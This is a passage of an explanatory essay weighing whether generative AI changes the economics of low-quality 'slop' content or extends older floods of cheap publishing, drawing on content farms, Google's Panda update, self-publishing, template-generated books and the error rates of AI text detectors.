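# Does Generative AI Change the Economics of Low-Quality Content, or Extend the Old Problem of Cheap Publishing?

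## The two views and the costs they dispute

Low-quality content is text that people publish because it earns more than it costs to make, though it is of little use to readers. Hack writers and small publishers sold it long before computers, and inventions that made publishing cheaper increased the supply. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made the writing itself cheap. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, people have used these models to fill online bookshops, websites and editors' inboxes with such text. Economists, technologists and critics disagree about whether this is a new kind of problem or more of an old one.

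The *shift view* holds that near-zero writing costs create a different kind of problem. When a person had to write every text, the labor limited how much weak text could reach editors and readers, and gave them a rough sign of how serious the writer was. Without that labor, text multiplies faster than anyone can check it. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that checkers give up when checking a piece costs more than they expect to gain, and that writers who spent years learning their trade must then compete on price with output that cost almost nothing.

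The *continuity view* holds that generative AI extends earlier falls in publishing costs and calls for similar remedies. Jason Crawford argues in *In defense of slop*, published by The Roots of Progress, that people make things when the value exceeds the cost of creation, so when that cost falls, output grows and average quality drops, but people also have more room to experiment. Search engines and directories helped readers cope with the flood of amateur web pages, and Crawford expects better discovery tools to do the same now.

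Both camps accept that writing has become very cheap. Crawford says that AI lowers the cost of creation as well as that of publication. In Scientific American's *The Slop Cycle*, Deni Ellis Béchard places AI output in a centuries-old cycle of rubbish and art, but concedes that the cost to makers has collapsed while the cost to everyone else is high. The camps disagree about how large these other costs are, who bears them, and whether anyone can reduce them as fast as the cost of writing has fallen.

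### What counts as low-quality content

Low-quality content made by AI is usually called "slop". In *Defective, Amplified, Contested*, Li and Banks (2026) trace the word to around 1400, when it meant waste, and found people on the forum 4chan using it in the 2010s for lazily made films and other culture. Dictionaries added definitions in 2025 that differ on whether slop must be made by AI. Cambridge's entry covers very low-quality online content, "especially" when AI creates it, so human work can qualify. Merriam-Webster, which chose slop as its word of the year, ties the word to AI and usually to production in quantity (Fortune, 2025).

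*AI slop* here means low-quality content that people make in bulk with generative AI. Most AI-assisted writing need not be slop. Three cases show what the term includes and excludes.

Suppose a freelancer, without using AI, spends twenty minutes rewording other websites' advice on descaling a kettle so that a page can attract search traffic and carry advertisements. The article contains nothing readers couldn't have found in the kettle's manual, and it exists because it was cheap to produce, which makes it low-quality content.

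Suppose a housing adviser has a model draft a guide to a confusing benefits form, corrects it line by line and posts it, and readers then manage to fill in the form. The guide is neither low-quality content nor slop. The programmer Simon Willison made the same distinction early on in *Slop is the new name for unwanted AI-generated content* (2024), which reserved the word for material that is "mindlessly generated" and pushed at people who never asked for it. His example was a Microsoft travel guide to Ottawa that listed the city's food bank among the sights, a mistake that a minute's review would have caught.

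A competent AI novel that nobody asked for is a harder case. It fits much of the description of typical slop that Kommers, Duede and colleagues (2026) give in *Why Slop Matters*: surface competence with little beneath it, far less effort than the result would otherwise need, and suitability for mass production. But nobody asks for most first novels either. Kommers and colleagues also point out that people want many niche works whose audience is too small to make them worthwhile for a human author. A mystery set among beekeepers may have only forty readers and still delight them. There is also evidence that readers can like AI prose. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), trained writers and AI models imitated well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words. When the models worked from a prompt alone, readers with a graduate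 degree in creative writing strongly preferred the human passages, while general readers rated the AI's writing quality higher. Both groups preferred the AI passages once a model had been further trained on each author's complete works. A novel, however, has to hold together for much longer than these passages.

If readers enjoy the novel, it is not low-quality content, however little work went into it, but it can still do harm. Ten thousand such novels compete with everyone else's for the same buyers, and each book earns less when the number of books grows faster than the money or attention available for them. This is called *dilution*, and it can happen even if none of the books are bad. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) locates the threat to authors in "scale rather than quality". Some of the most serious claims for the shift view are therefore about text that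 is not slop.

Whether a text is "of little use" also depends on the reader, which makes slop hard to count directly. For *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) paid professional copy-editors to mark up news articles and answers to search queries. The editors agreed fairly well on which passages were faulty. But on whether a whole text was slop, agreement between pairs of editors ranged from −0.12 to 0.11, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This measure can understate agreement when few texts get the label, but a second measure that corrects for this was also low. Researchers mostly count other things, such as sales, ratings or signs of machine authorship.

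### Who pays for a text to reach a reader

The cost of bringing a text to a reader has five parts.

| Part | What it covers | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | Research, drafting, revision | The author, or whoever commissions the text |
| Publishing | Printing, hosting, listing in a shop or catalog | The publisher; online, often the platform |
| Distribution and promotion | Delivery, advertising, the retailer's cut | The publisher, or an author who self-publishes |
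| Evaluation by filters | Editors' reading, peer review, search ranking, spam removal | Publishers, journals and platforms, with much unpaid help from reviewers |
| The reader's time | Finding the text, reading it, giving up on it | The reader |

The people who write and promote a text mostly hope to earn something from it, so they have a reason to stop when the likely return is too small. The work of evaluating and reading it falls largely on others, who spend time on it even when it turns out to be worthless. *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (2026) treats this as a form of pollution, because someone who uses a model for profit ignores the extra searching that its output imposes on every other user of the platform.

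The technology analyst Ben Thompson uses a similar chain in Stratechery's *Content and Community*: having an idea, putting it into words, duplicating it, distributing it and consuming it. In Thompson's account, the printing press removed the bottleneck in duplication, the internet removed the one in distribution, and AI is now removing the one in putting ideas into words. The chain has no separate step for evaluation, the point on which the two views differ most.

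Economists also divide production costs into set-up and marginal costs. *Set-up cost* is what a maker pays once, before making the first piece, and *marginal cost* is the cost of making one more. For a lost-cat poster, the set-up cost is the evening spent finding a photograph and designing the page, and the marginal cost is a few cents per photocopy. The internet cut the marginal cost of another *copy* of an article to almost nothing, but writing another *article* still took an afternoon. Language models have cut the marginal cost of another article. A business that once saved money by showing one text to a million people can now afford to produce a million texts, each for a handful of readers.

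Readers rarely face all that text without a *filter*, which is anything that decides what they see, such as an editor, a search ranking, a review score or a spam classifier. Someone who picks a restaurant by its star rating is using a filter. Hundreds of earlier diners have already borne the *evaluation cost*, the time or money it takes to find out whether something is good, and the newcomer gets the result for free. The drawback is that a good restaurant that opened last week has no rating yet.

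Technology has done least to reduce the cost of the reader's time. The economist Herbert Simon explained why in a 1971 essay quoted by Conversable Economist (2015). Information consumes its recipients' attention, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention." Simon told friends to include reading time when working out what their newspaper cost them. A person who pays $3 for a paper, reads it for 45 minutes and values an hour at $20 has spent $18, of which the publisher receives $3. Simon also described a foreign ministry whose teletypes fell behind when much was happening in the world. *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971* (Caulfield, 2018) reports that the ministry bought much faster printers, and that apparently no one asked whether the officials could read that much more.

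As a remedy, Simon proposed the rule that a new machine or department saves attention only if it takes in more information than it puts out. A language model can meet that condition by reading a thousand articles and passing on the best three, or fail it by drafting a thousand more. Supporters of both views can therefore cite Simon, and much depends on which use grows faster.

### What a language model changes

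A language model can write fluent text on almost any subject for very little money. The company that runs it charges by the token, which is a word or piece of a word. In late November 2026, the main price list in OpenAI's *Flagship models* ran from $0.50 per million output tokens for the cheapest model to $50 for the most expensive. At roughly four tokens to three English words, a 1,000-word article costs about seven cents from the most expensive model and less than a tenth of a cent from the cheapest. A 100,000-word novel costs about $6.70 from the former and seven cents from the latter. Instructions, hidden reasoning and discarded drafts add to the bill. Chakrabarty and colleagues studied a more expensive case, in which the user first trains a model on one author's books. The median cost was $81 per author, about 0.3% of what the writers in their study would charge for a 100,000-word manuscript,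 which implies a fee of some $27,000. Their figure leaves out the human work of turning raw output into a coherent, publishable book. Costs therefore fall most steeply for producers of slop, who skip that work, while careful authors still pay for it.

### How AI text detectors err

Much of the evidence on both sides rests on *AI text detectors*, programs that estimate whether a machine wrote a text. Some learn from labeled examples of human and machine writing. Others measure how predictable the wording is to a language model, on the theory that machine text is more predictable. Both kinds produce a score, and the user chooses the threshold above which a text counts as AI. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) distinguish two errors. A false negative is machine text that the detector labels human, and a false positive is human text that it labels AI. Raising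 the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. Short texts contain little evidence for a detector to use, and the commercial tools that Jabarian and Imas tested were less accurate on passages under 50 words, according to Chicago Booth.

Error rates differ widely between detectors. According to BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), the best commercial product, Pangram, made almost no errors, while open-source detectors misclassified up to 78% of human text in the same tests. Results also depend on who is writing. *Style as a Confound* (2026) covers academic texts by non-native English writers from 2018 to 2022, most of them written too early for ChatGPT to have influenced them. One detector flagged 0.2% of these texts as AI, and another flagged all of them. Schnell's *Who Wrote This?* (2026) cites an older test in which seven detectors wrongly flagged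 an average of 61.3% of 91 essays by non-native speakers. After AI reworked the essays, the rate fell to 11.6%.

Detectors can also miss machine text. Pangram caught 97% of the passages that Chakrabarty and colleagues obtained by ordinary prompting, but only 3% of those from models with extra training on a single author. Two studies can get different results from the same software on the same texts, depending on the confidence threshold they set and how they count "mixed" verdicts, for texts the detector classifies as part human and part machine. Epoch AI, a research group, counts a mixed verdict on a fully machine-written passage as a miss. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), counting mixed verdicts as AI use and loosening the confidence threshold together raised one detector's false-positive rate about tenfold.

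For anyone counting texts, these errors do not simply cancel out. Let *p* be the true share of machine-written texts, *s* the share of those that the detector catches, and *e* its false-positive rate. The detector will flag a share

*f* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*e*

and a researcher who knows *s* and *e* can work back to the truth with *p* = (*f* − *e*)/(*s* − *e*). Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, give realistic values for one open detector on English web pages: it catches about 72.5% of fully machine-written text and wrongly flags 4.5% of human pages. If only 1% of pages are machine-written, it flags 5.2%, and about six in seven of the flagged pages are human work. If 20% are machine-written, it flags 18.1%, which is slightly too few. An uncorrected count from this detector would thus make AI text look too common in the early years and its later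 growth too slow.

The correction is accurate only if the estimates of the detector's false positive and false negative rates are accurate. To measure false positives, researchers usually run the detector on texts older than ChatGPT, where nearly every flag must be a mistake. Visokay and colleagues set their detector's threshold to give 1% false positives on test data, but on real pages from 2019 to 2021 it gave 4.5% for English-only pages and 28.5% for bilingual ones. False negatives are harder to measure because researchers need texts known to come from a machine, and the available collections lean toward models from 2023. The same detector caught only about 36% of machine text in languages other than English.

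A researcher who knows a detector's error rates can use them to correct a count across thousands of texts, but not to correct the verdict on a single text. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review, days after the award, because a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI, and Visokay and colleagues, who describe the case, knew of no conclusive finding. Detector scores also don't measure quality. A detector might well flag the housing adviser's guide, and it would probably pass the freelancer's article on kettles.

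## How publishing became cheap before language models

Complaints that cheap printing produced too many bad books are almost as old as printing. In 1680 the philosopher Leibniz worried about a "horrible mass of books" that kept growing. In 1729 Alexander Pope joked, in mock-scholarly material added to his satire *The Dunciad*, that paper had become so cheap and printers so numerous that "a deluge of authors covered the land". Of the five costs of bringing a text to a reader, the press had reduced only the cost of publishing. Once a printer had set the type, another copy took little more than paper, ink and a few minutes' work. Somebody still had to write every page, and a bookseller still had to pay for a whole edition before selling any of it. That expense acted as a crude filter, because nobody could afford to print everything. Library catalogs also helped readers choose books, as did learned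 journals, which began reporting on new books in 1665.

### Desktop publishing and blogs

Desktop publishing made it cheaper to prepare a page. In 1985 Apple began selling the LaserWriter, a $6,995 laser printer, and Aldus released PageMaker, a program for arranging text and pictures on a Macintosh screen. Until then, a tenants' association that wanted a professional-looking newsletter had to pay a typesetter, and someone had to paste the columns onto boards by hand. With PageMaker and a LaserWriter, one volunteer could do the job in an afternoon.

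The set-up cost of a small publication fell steeply, but the cost of each additional copy hardly changed, and writing took as long as before. Newsletters, flyers and small magazines multiplied. Designers called beginners' pages "ransom notes" to mock their jumble of typefaces. No important new filter developed in response, probably because distribution was still so expensive (mailing even a dull newsletter to 5,000 people meant buying 5,000 stamps).

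Free blogging services such as Blogger, which opened in 1999, let people publish on the web by typing into a box. Bloggers paid no postage because readers loaded the page themselves. The costs of publishing and distribution fell to almost nothing at the same time, as they already had for email spammers. Writing a post still took an evening, and finding an audience could take years. By the spring of 2007, the blog search engine Technorati was tracking more than 70 million blogs.

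Much of the filtering relied on links. Google ranked a page partly by how many other pages linked to it and how well linked those pages were. A blogger who linked to a good post therefore helped strangers find it through search, usually without intending to. Millions of people who were reading anyway shared the work of evaluating posts, and most posts that nobody recommended stayed out of sight.

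### Self-publishing

Books took longer to become cheap to publish, because a print run is expensive and unsold copies are worth little. From the late 1990s, print-on-demand companies offered to store a book as a computer file and print each copy only after a customer ordered it. This removed the set-up cost of a print run, though each copy cost more than it would have in bulk. Amazon's Kindle e-reader reduced both costs. It launched in November 2007 with a service that let authors upload books and sell them in the same shop as the big publishers. According to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *The Publishing Ecosystem in the Digital Era*, US sales of general-interest ebooks rose from $69 million in 2008 to $1.5 billion in 2012.

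Authors still spent months or years writing, and those who published themselves also took on the editing, cover and promotion. The biggest change was in when books were evaluated. Agents and publishers used to reject the great majority of manuscripts before any reader saw them. Now readers could reject books themselves after publication, partly at their own expense.

Waldfogel and Reimers (2015), in *Storming the gatekeepers*, found that the number of self-published works had grown by almost 300% since 2006 and had overtaken the number from traditional publishers. Peukert and Reimers (2018), in *Digital Disintermediation and Efficiency in the Market for Ideas*, reported that the total number of new books available to consumers almost doubled after the self-publishing platforms arrived.

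Some of the new books were popular. In Waldfogel and Reimers's data, books that were originally self-published first reached the bestseller lists in 2011. By 2013 they made up a tenth of bestseller listings and a tenth of estimated unit sales, and in romantic fiction almost a third. Waldfogel and Reimers attribute this to the difficulty of predicting which books people will like. If a publisher receives 1,000 manuscripts, of which 20 would sell well, and can afford to print 100, editors who spot only half of the 20 will reject the other ten. When all 1,000 are published, readers gain those ten books, along with 890 others that most of them will never need to look at. Readers gain more from having everything published when editors guess wrong more often.

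Waldfogel and Reimers also estimated that lower prices had increased consumer surplus, the value buyers get beyond what they pay, by $2 billion to $3 billion a year. That estimate covers the benefit of cheaper books, not the benefit of the extra titles. Complete data on ebook sales did not exist, so the sales shares in the bestseller figures are based on estimates. Bestseller lists also include only successful books, so the quality of the average book could have fallen sharply. Still, the bestseller figures show that publishing many unfiltered titles can leave readers better off, as long as readers have a way to find the good ones.

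For books, much of that guidance came from customers' star ratings. Reimers and Waldfogel (2019), in *Digitization and Product Discovery*, compared these with professional reviews in the New York Times and other major outlets, using daily prices and Amazon sales ranks for thousands of 2018's bestselling titles. They point out that the growth in titles strained the traditional sources of advice, while crowd ratings could supply information on every product. A newspaper can review only a few books a week, while ratings increase with the number of buyers, though someone has to buy each book before it has any. Whether enough readers would keep buying unrated books became a more pressing question when releases on Amazon jumped after 2022.

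### Content farms

Most blogs earned their authors nothing, so few of them were low-quality content in the commercial sense. Demand Media wrote in its *Form 10-K* for 2011, an annual report filed with US regulators, that publishing tools had let many individuals put text online, but that the difficulty of making a profit had left the field "largely to bloggers and passionate enthusiasts". The company, founded in California in 2006, set out to publish at a profit. It became the best-known *content farm*, a business that publishes large numbers of cheap articles chosen to attract search traffic and advertising.

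The company started with the advertising and worked back to the article, a process Davis Shaver described in a 2010 guide to the industry for the website MediaShift. One program combined data on people's searches, the keywords advertisers were buying and what had already been published to produce bundles of promising keywords. A second program turned these into headlines. After a person checked a headline, it went into an online pool where freelancers could claim it as an assignment. According to the company, titles chosen this way earned 4.9 times as much as titles that editors thought up.

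Poynter (2009), a journalism institute, reported that more than 10,000 freelancers were working to order for Demand Media, producing some 4,000 articles and videos a day for $15 an article and $20 a video. By the second quarter of 2010 the daily average was above 5,700, according to CBS News' *Demand Media IPO Filing Shines Harsh Light on Its Strategy*. In Time's *Working for the Web's Big Content Machine*, a reporter tried the work for an evening and earned $7.50 for finding out whether giraffes are sacred and $15 each for tips on recovering data from a hard disk and advice on burnt carpet.

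Other companies had similar plans. Yahoo paid over $100 million for Associated Content, whose staff reviewed more than 50,000 pieces a month. Examiner.com let its contributors choose their own topics and, according to Shaver, produced more than 90,000 pieces a month.

Promotion and writing had both become cheaper for content farms. Search engines sent them readers for free, so they needed little other promotion, and they could hire writers cheaply. Demand Media thought that a weak job market and newspaper layoffs had helped it find writers. It earned $10.69 per thousand page views on its own sites in 2009 and $15.14 in 2011. At those rates, an article whose writer was paid $15 earned back that fee after about 1,400 views in 2009 and just under 1,000 in 2011. An article from OpenAI's most expensive model now costs seven cents, which it would have earned back after five views at the 2011 rate.

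A person still had to write each piece. One contributor, commenting under Shaver's guide, reported finishing two or three articles in three hours. At that speed, 4,000 pieces a day would take 4,000 to 6,000 hours of daily work before editing. Demand Media put articles through copy-editing, fact-checking and an automated plagiarism check, and some contributors commenting there were proud of their work, including a 1,700-word pattern for a crocheted coat. But the business rewarded any title that people might search for, however little there was to tell them. Fortune's *Lack of demand for Demand Media* (2010) picked out the title "How to Calculate Age From Birthdate".

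Demand Media sold shares to the public at $17 in January 2011, and a day later they stood at $22.61. That price valued the company at $1.9 billion, against $1.5 billion for the New York Times Company, according to an article carried by RealClearMarkets. Demand Media's revenue had reached $253 million in 2010, but about $100 million came from a separate business that registered internet domain names. The company lost money every year from 2009 to 2011. The table shows results from Demand Media's report for 2011 and its *Form 10-K* for 2013.

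| Year | Total revenue | Content and media revenue | Page views on its own sites | Revenue per 1,000 of those views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | $198m | $108m | 6.8bn | $10.69 |
| 2010 | $253m | $153m | 8.2bn | $13.45 |
| 2011 | $325m | $205m | 10.4bn | $15.14 |
| 2012 | $381m | $246m | 13.2bn | $13.53 |
| 2013 | $395m | $246m | 16.3bn | $11.96 |

### How much of the decline Panda explains

Google responded to the content farms by changing how it ranked sites. Days before the share sale, it hinted in a blog post that it would do more against low-quality content, as the research firm Renaissance Capital noted at the time. In late February 2011 it released an update to its ranking formula, code-named Panda, which it expected to noticeably change the results of about 12% of searches. Google's engineers had asked outside testers questions such as whether they would trust a site with their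 credit card, and had then looked for measurable features that separated the trusted sites from the others. Weak pages could also lower the ranking of the whole site they were on, so a content farm that published one more bad article could now lose readers on its other pages.

Demand Media's largest site, eHow, a collection of how-to articles, seems to have escaped the first version of Google's change. Its US audience peaked at 70.5 million visitors in March 2011, according to the Benton Institute's *Demand Media's eHow Learns Hard Lessons*. In April Google extended the change to all searches in English. Sistrix, an outside firm, estimated that eHow's placement in search results fell by 66% that month. Demand Media called that figure "significantly overstated", according to Poynter's *Demand Media shares drop as it defends eHow decline*. The company admitted only to "moderately lower" growth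 in page views in the statement reprinted in The Domains' *Demand Media Issues Statement On Google's Panda & It's Effect on eHow* (2011).

Later figures fall between these two accounts. Mangalindan (2011), in *Analysts like Demand Media. Its writers?*, reported that referrals from search had dropped by 20% and eHow's page views by 12%. These figures are consistent, since Google searches supplied about 54% of eHow's page views in 2011 and losing a fifth of those would cut the total by about 11%. By January 2012 eHow had some 48 million US visitors a month, about a third fewer than at its peak. Google's changes explain a loss of that size better than any other event in those ten months, and Demand Media itself attributed the fall in traffic to them.

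The effect on revenue was much smaller at first. eHow brought in about 31% of the company's revenue in 2011, or roughly $100 million. If that revenue fell in proportion to eHow's audience, a 12% to 32% drop would cost the company $12 million to $32 million a year. Yet the company's content revenue grew by $53 million in 2011 and another $41 million in 2012. Page views across its own sites rose by about a quarter each year from 2011 to 2013, so its other sites must have more than made up for eHow's losses.

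Panda had a faster effect on what the company commissioned. Before the change, freelancers could usually choose from tens of thousands of assignments, and on one day in 2010 the backlog reached 150,000. By November 2011, the freelancers who spoke to Mangalindan were seeing 500 new assignments a day, and sometimes only 150. One of them got up at midnight to wait for titles to appear. The company removed some old articles and announced that it would publish fewer short ones and more video. By then its shares had fallen nearly 69% since it went public, although quarterly revenue was still rising. Shareholders had paid for years of growth from $15 articles, which now looked unlikely.

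The collapse in revenue came later and had several causes. eHow's US audience was still 46.3 million in September 2013, close to its level twenty months earlier, but it had fallen to about 30 million by February 2014. Demand Media's *Form 10-K* for 2015 reports visits and revenue per thousand visits separately. Its figures do not match the table above because the company had by then spun off its domain-name business and redrawn its categories. Between 2013 and 2015, visits fell by 16% and revenue per thousand visits fell by 55%, from $48.39 to $21.87. Together these declines reduced content revenue from about $195 million to $74 million. The fall in visits alone would have reduced it to about $163 million, and the fall in revenue per visit alone to about $88 million.

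Demand Media blamed the drop in visits on further changes by search engines and on its own removal of weak and duplicate articles. It blamed the drop in income per visit on lower prices for advertising clicks across the industry, its decision to show fewer advertisements on some pages, and readers' move to phones, where advertisements earn less. The two drops are partly connected. A company that search engines have marked down for poor quality has a reason to remove some of its advertisements, and visitors from search may have brought in more income than others. But even allowing generously for this, most of the later fall in revenue came from the advertising market and the company's own choices.

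Panda therefore explains most of eHow's lost audience in 2011 and the sudden shortage of $15 assignments, but only a minor part of Demand Media's financial decline after 2013. This still gives the continuity view substantial support, because one company's filter made mass-produced articles a bad investment within a year. Panda had some advantages that a later filter might lack. The articles came from a handful of large businesses with recognizable websites, and these businesses had to pay for every article they hoped would rank. Google acted only after Demand Media had been publishing for about five years, and it had been earning money from advertisements on the same pages. Google has since rewritten its rules on mass-produced pages more than once.

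### Books from a template

All these publishers depended on people to write, but Philip M. Parker, a professor at the business school INSEAD, used computers to generate most of his books. His company, ICON Group, had a patented system that filled templates with figures and text from databases. One of the resulting books forecast the Indian market for "Consumer Non-Riding Dual-Stage Snow Throwers and Snow Blowers" up to 2012. Neatorama's *A literary-technical tour de force, and the man behind it* (2010) puts his total at well over 200,000 books, at about twenty minutes each. Writer Beware's *Philip M. Parker*, which draws on a 2008 New York Times report, says he had 60 to 70 computers and six or seven programmers. If each machine made one book at a time, they could have produced 200,000 books in about six weeks.

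The New York Times put the cost of one of Philip Parker's automatically generated books at about 12 cents in electricity. When an interviewer quoted this figure in O'Reilly's *Philip Parker, Developer of Automated Authoring Platform*, Parker replied that setting up a new genre could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more in programming, data licenses, editing and research. Many genres took about a year to build, and some took three to five.

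The cost of an average title therefore depends on how many titles share the set-up cost. If *F* is the set-up cost of a genre, *c* the marginal cost of a title and *n* the number of titles, the average cost is

*F*/*n* + *c*

A set-up cost of $300,000 spread over 10,000 titles would come to $30 each, and the 12 cents of electricity would hardly matter. Over 100,000 titles, it would come to $3 each. Parker had 17 genres at the time of the interview, or around 12,000 titles per genre, so the first case is probably closer to his position. At $30, a whole book cost as much as two articles from Demand Media's freelancers.

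The method worked only where one template could serve thousands of titles. A market report has the same structure whether it covers snow blowers in India or suitcases in Croatia, so the titles can come from a list of products and countries. A program built for such reports can't write a guide to a benefits form or a mystery set among beekeepers. Parker would have needed other programs for those, and in most genres he would not have found enough near-identical books to pay for one.

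It is harder to judge whether Parker's books were low-quality than their titles suggest. In *Is automated publishing the future?*, a report for the radio program Marketplace, he told Caitlan Carroll that perhaps ten people in the world might care about a given subject, but that extra titles cost him so little that he might as well serve them. By then he claimed to have produced more than a million books, at a production cost of 23 cents each, and was selling trade reports for $400 to $700. At an average cost of $30 a title, one sale at $400 would pay for thirteen titles. According to O'Reilly's interview, consulting firms and investment banks bought the reports, which suggests that somebody found them useful. Parker guessed that his health guides got his worst reviews. By his account, professionals had written all the text in those guides, and the computer had only formatted them and compiled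 the indexes and glossaries.

Libraries did part of the filtering. Merrilee Proffitt, who worked for the library organization OCLC, found 7,914 of Parker's publications in its international catalog, about 4% of what he was then said to have produced. A librarian at the University of California told Carroll that readers had borrowed most of the university's copies at least once or twice. Geoffrey Bowker, a professor there, was more worried, because many libraries automatically buy books under certain subject headings even when nobody is likely to read them. Buying by subject gives libraries little protection against someone who can produce a title for every subject.

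Parker's books show that the marginal cost of writing could be near zero before language models existed, but starting on a new genre was still expensive for him. The developer of a language model also pays a very large set-up cost, but pays it once for all genres and spreads it over all its customers. A customer who wants one guide to one form can therefore get it for a few cents, without 10,000 similar titles to justify the work.

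## The argument that near-zero writing cost changes the problem

Supporters of the shift view believe that language models have removed the main limit on weak text, because a single piece in almost any genre now costs so little to write. Their argument rests on these premises:

1. Earlier technologies made it cheaper to copy a text and to list it where readers might find it, but a person still had to write it.
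2. That labor limited how much weak text was worth making.
3. Language models remove the limit, and they remove it in every genre at once.
4. The cost of judging a text has not fallen as far as the cost of writing one.
5. Weak text therefore gains on good text.

### The time it takes to write

In *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders start from the first two premises. They write that institutions that accept text from the public "relied on the difficulty of writing and cognition to limit volume". Hardly anyone had planned this limit, which existed because writing took time that people wanted for other things.

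Content farms had to pay for writers' time. Hiar (2010), in *Writers Explain What It's Like Toiling on the Content Farm*, interviewed an adjunct professor named Christopher who made himself write at least three pieces an hour for Demand Media, three hours a day. At about $15 a piece, he earned some $45 an hour, and he refused the work whenever something else paid better. He left a rival service, AOL's Seed, after it bought only one of his three articles. A contributor's account in the Los Angeles Times' *The Writing Life* (2010) describes a holiday weekend when Demand Media offered six $500 bonuses by lottery, with better odds for those who submitted more. The lottery suggests that the company could not get all the text it wanted at its usual fee.

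Some human writing was already almost free before language models, but only in limited quantities. According to Hiar, Yahoo's Associated Content paid as little as five cents an article, roughly what a language model costs now, though a contributor commenting under Hiar's article put typical fees there at $8 to $25. Some people will write for almost nothing because they enjoy it or hope for a share of the advertising income. But they decide what to write and when to stop, so no company could have ordered a million articles from them at five cents each. A language model can produce that many for about $50,000.

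### How far the break-even point falls

An article that earns money from advertising is worth making if it attracts enough views to cover its cost. Let *w* be the cost of writing it, *o* all its other costs, and *a* the advertising income from a thousand views. The article breaks even at

1,000 × (*w* + *o*)/*a* views

Suppose that *a* is $5, that a model writes an article for five cents, and that editing, hosting and replacing banned accounts add $1 per article. These three figures are assumptions, but the $15 for a human writer is what Demand Media paid.

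| Other costs per article | Views needed at $15 for writing | Views needed at 5 cents for writing | Fall in the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 10 | 300-fold |
| $1 | 3,200 | 210 | about 15-fold |
| $3.50 | 3,700 | 710 | about 5-fold |

Writing became 300 times cheaper, but with $1 of other costs the threshold fell only about 15-fold, and even free writing could not reduce it more than 16-fold. The last row replaces the assumed dollar with the $3.50 that Demand Media paid its copy editors, according to Mediaite's *Demand Studios Produces Millions of Articles, Thousands of Poor Writers*. A producer who wants the full benefit of cheap writing therefore has to skip the editing too. With ten cents of other costs, the threshold would fall about a hundredfold, from 3,020 views to 30.

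Some of the other costs are hard to avoid. Brown Brothers Media buys online publications with existing reputations and fills them with AI-generated articles. Harrison Dupré and Christian (2026), in *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire*, counted many thousands of articles a month. In 2025 the company claimed more than 50 million monthly page views, which would bring in $250,000 a month at the assumed rate of $5 per thousand. But it had to buy the publications first, and it deleted large amounts of content when the two reporters started asking questions. Within two weeks of their article it had stopped publishing, at least for the time being, according to their follow-up, *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (2026). A dollar per article may be too low an estimate for a business that can lose all its websites this way.

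A lower threshold does not create new readers either. Ten thousand articles that need 210 views each still need 2.1 million views in total. But the same traffic can support about fifteen times as many articles as it could at the old threshold, which is a large increase, though far less than 300-fold. Advertising figures suggest that such pages are spreading. In *AI slop websites rise fivefold with GEO optimization*, Flynn and Fischer (2026) report that AI slop pages requested 184 million advertisements in January 2026 and 834 million in September. Not every request leads to a payment, because a page can request an advertisement and get none, and automated visitors can trigger requests as well as people.

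### Publishing first and judging later

Cheap production also lets publishers leave it to readers to find out whether a piece is any good. Suppose one article in a hundred becomes a hit worth $300 and the rest earn nothing. A publisher that spends $16 on each article would lose $1,300 by publishing all hundred, so it has to guess beforehand which ones will succeed. A publisher that spends $1.05 on each can publish them all for $105 and make a profit of $195.

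Jiaru Tang and three colleagues found people working this way when they studied Chinese makers of AI-generated short videos, who are usually anonymous, between 2023 and 2025. According to the summary of their study in the ADM+S Centre's *Behind "AI slop"* (2026), the makers treat their work as "disposable experiments". They derive a formula from viral videos, test it, mass-produce whatever attracts viewers across several accounts, and quickly abandon the formats that fail. A typical maker could produce more than 50 videos a week, and some reported earning 2,700 to 7,000 Australian dollars a month. If those earners also made more than 50 videos a week, they averaged at most about 12 to 32 Australian dollars per video, and a few hits probably brought in most of the money.

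Jason Crawford counts room to experiment among the benefits of cheap creation. The Chinese makers do learn what viewers want, but by using them as unpaid testers. Demand Media checked each headline at its own expense before it paid for an article, whereas viewers spend their time on the failures when a maker publishes everything.

Competition limits how much anyone can earn from this method. One maker told Tang and Wikström that he uses AI to "earn from productivity gap", by producing far more than people who work without it. The gap closes as others adopt the same tools. An influencer told them that China's short-video market was close to saturation, which pushed makers toward foreign platforms. Falling profits should eventually discourage some makers, but when another piece costs almost nothing to produce, earnings can fall a long way before people stop.

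### Every kind of text at once

Earlier floods of cheap text mostly hit one channel at a time, so the people who ran it could build a defense suited to it. Email services developed spam filters, and Google changed its search ranking. Schneier on Security lists floods of AI text in newspapers' letters pages, academic journals, courts, legislatures and hiring, among other places. A spam filter is little help to a judge who has to decide whether a filing has merit, and the overloaded editors of a small magazine don't have Google's engineers to build a defense for them.

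In many genres, however, writing was never the main expense. A report on a council meeting needs someone to attend the meeting, and a scientific paper usually needs an experiment or some data. Language models save perhaps an hour of work on an honest report of the meeting, while a fake one now takes almost no work at all. The old limit therefore still applies to genuine work. Supporters of the shift view can answer that this makes matters worse, because an editor sees only the text and has to find out whether anyone was at the meeting.

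Schneier and Sanders themselves raise a different difficulty for the argument: AI also helps people who have something worthwhile to say but can't say it well. Wealthy people could always hire someone to polish a job application or a letter to a legislator, and well-funded scientists could pay for help with their English. AI gives everyone else similar help, and some of the additional text comes from them, so a rise in volume is weaker evidence of a fall in quality. Schneier and Sanders see fraud as the real problem, as when a lobbyist sends hundreds of letters under different names. That distinction does little to help the people who receive the letters, since they must read the honest ones too.

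### Whether judging can keep up

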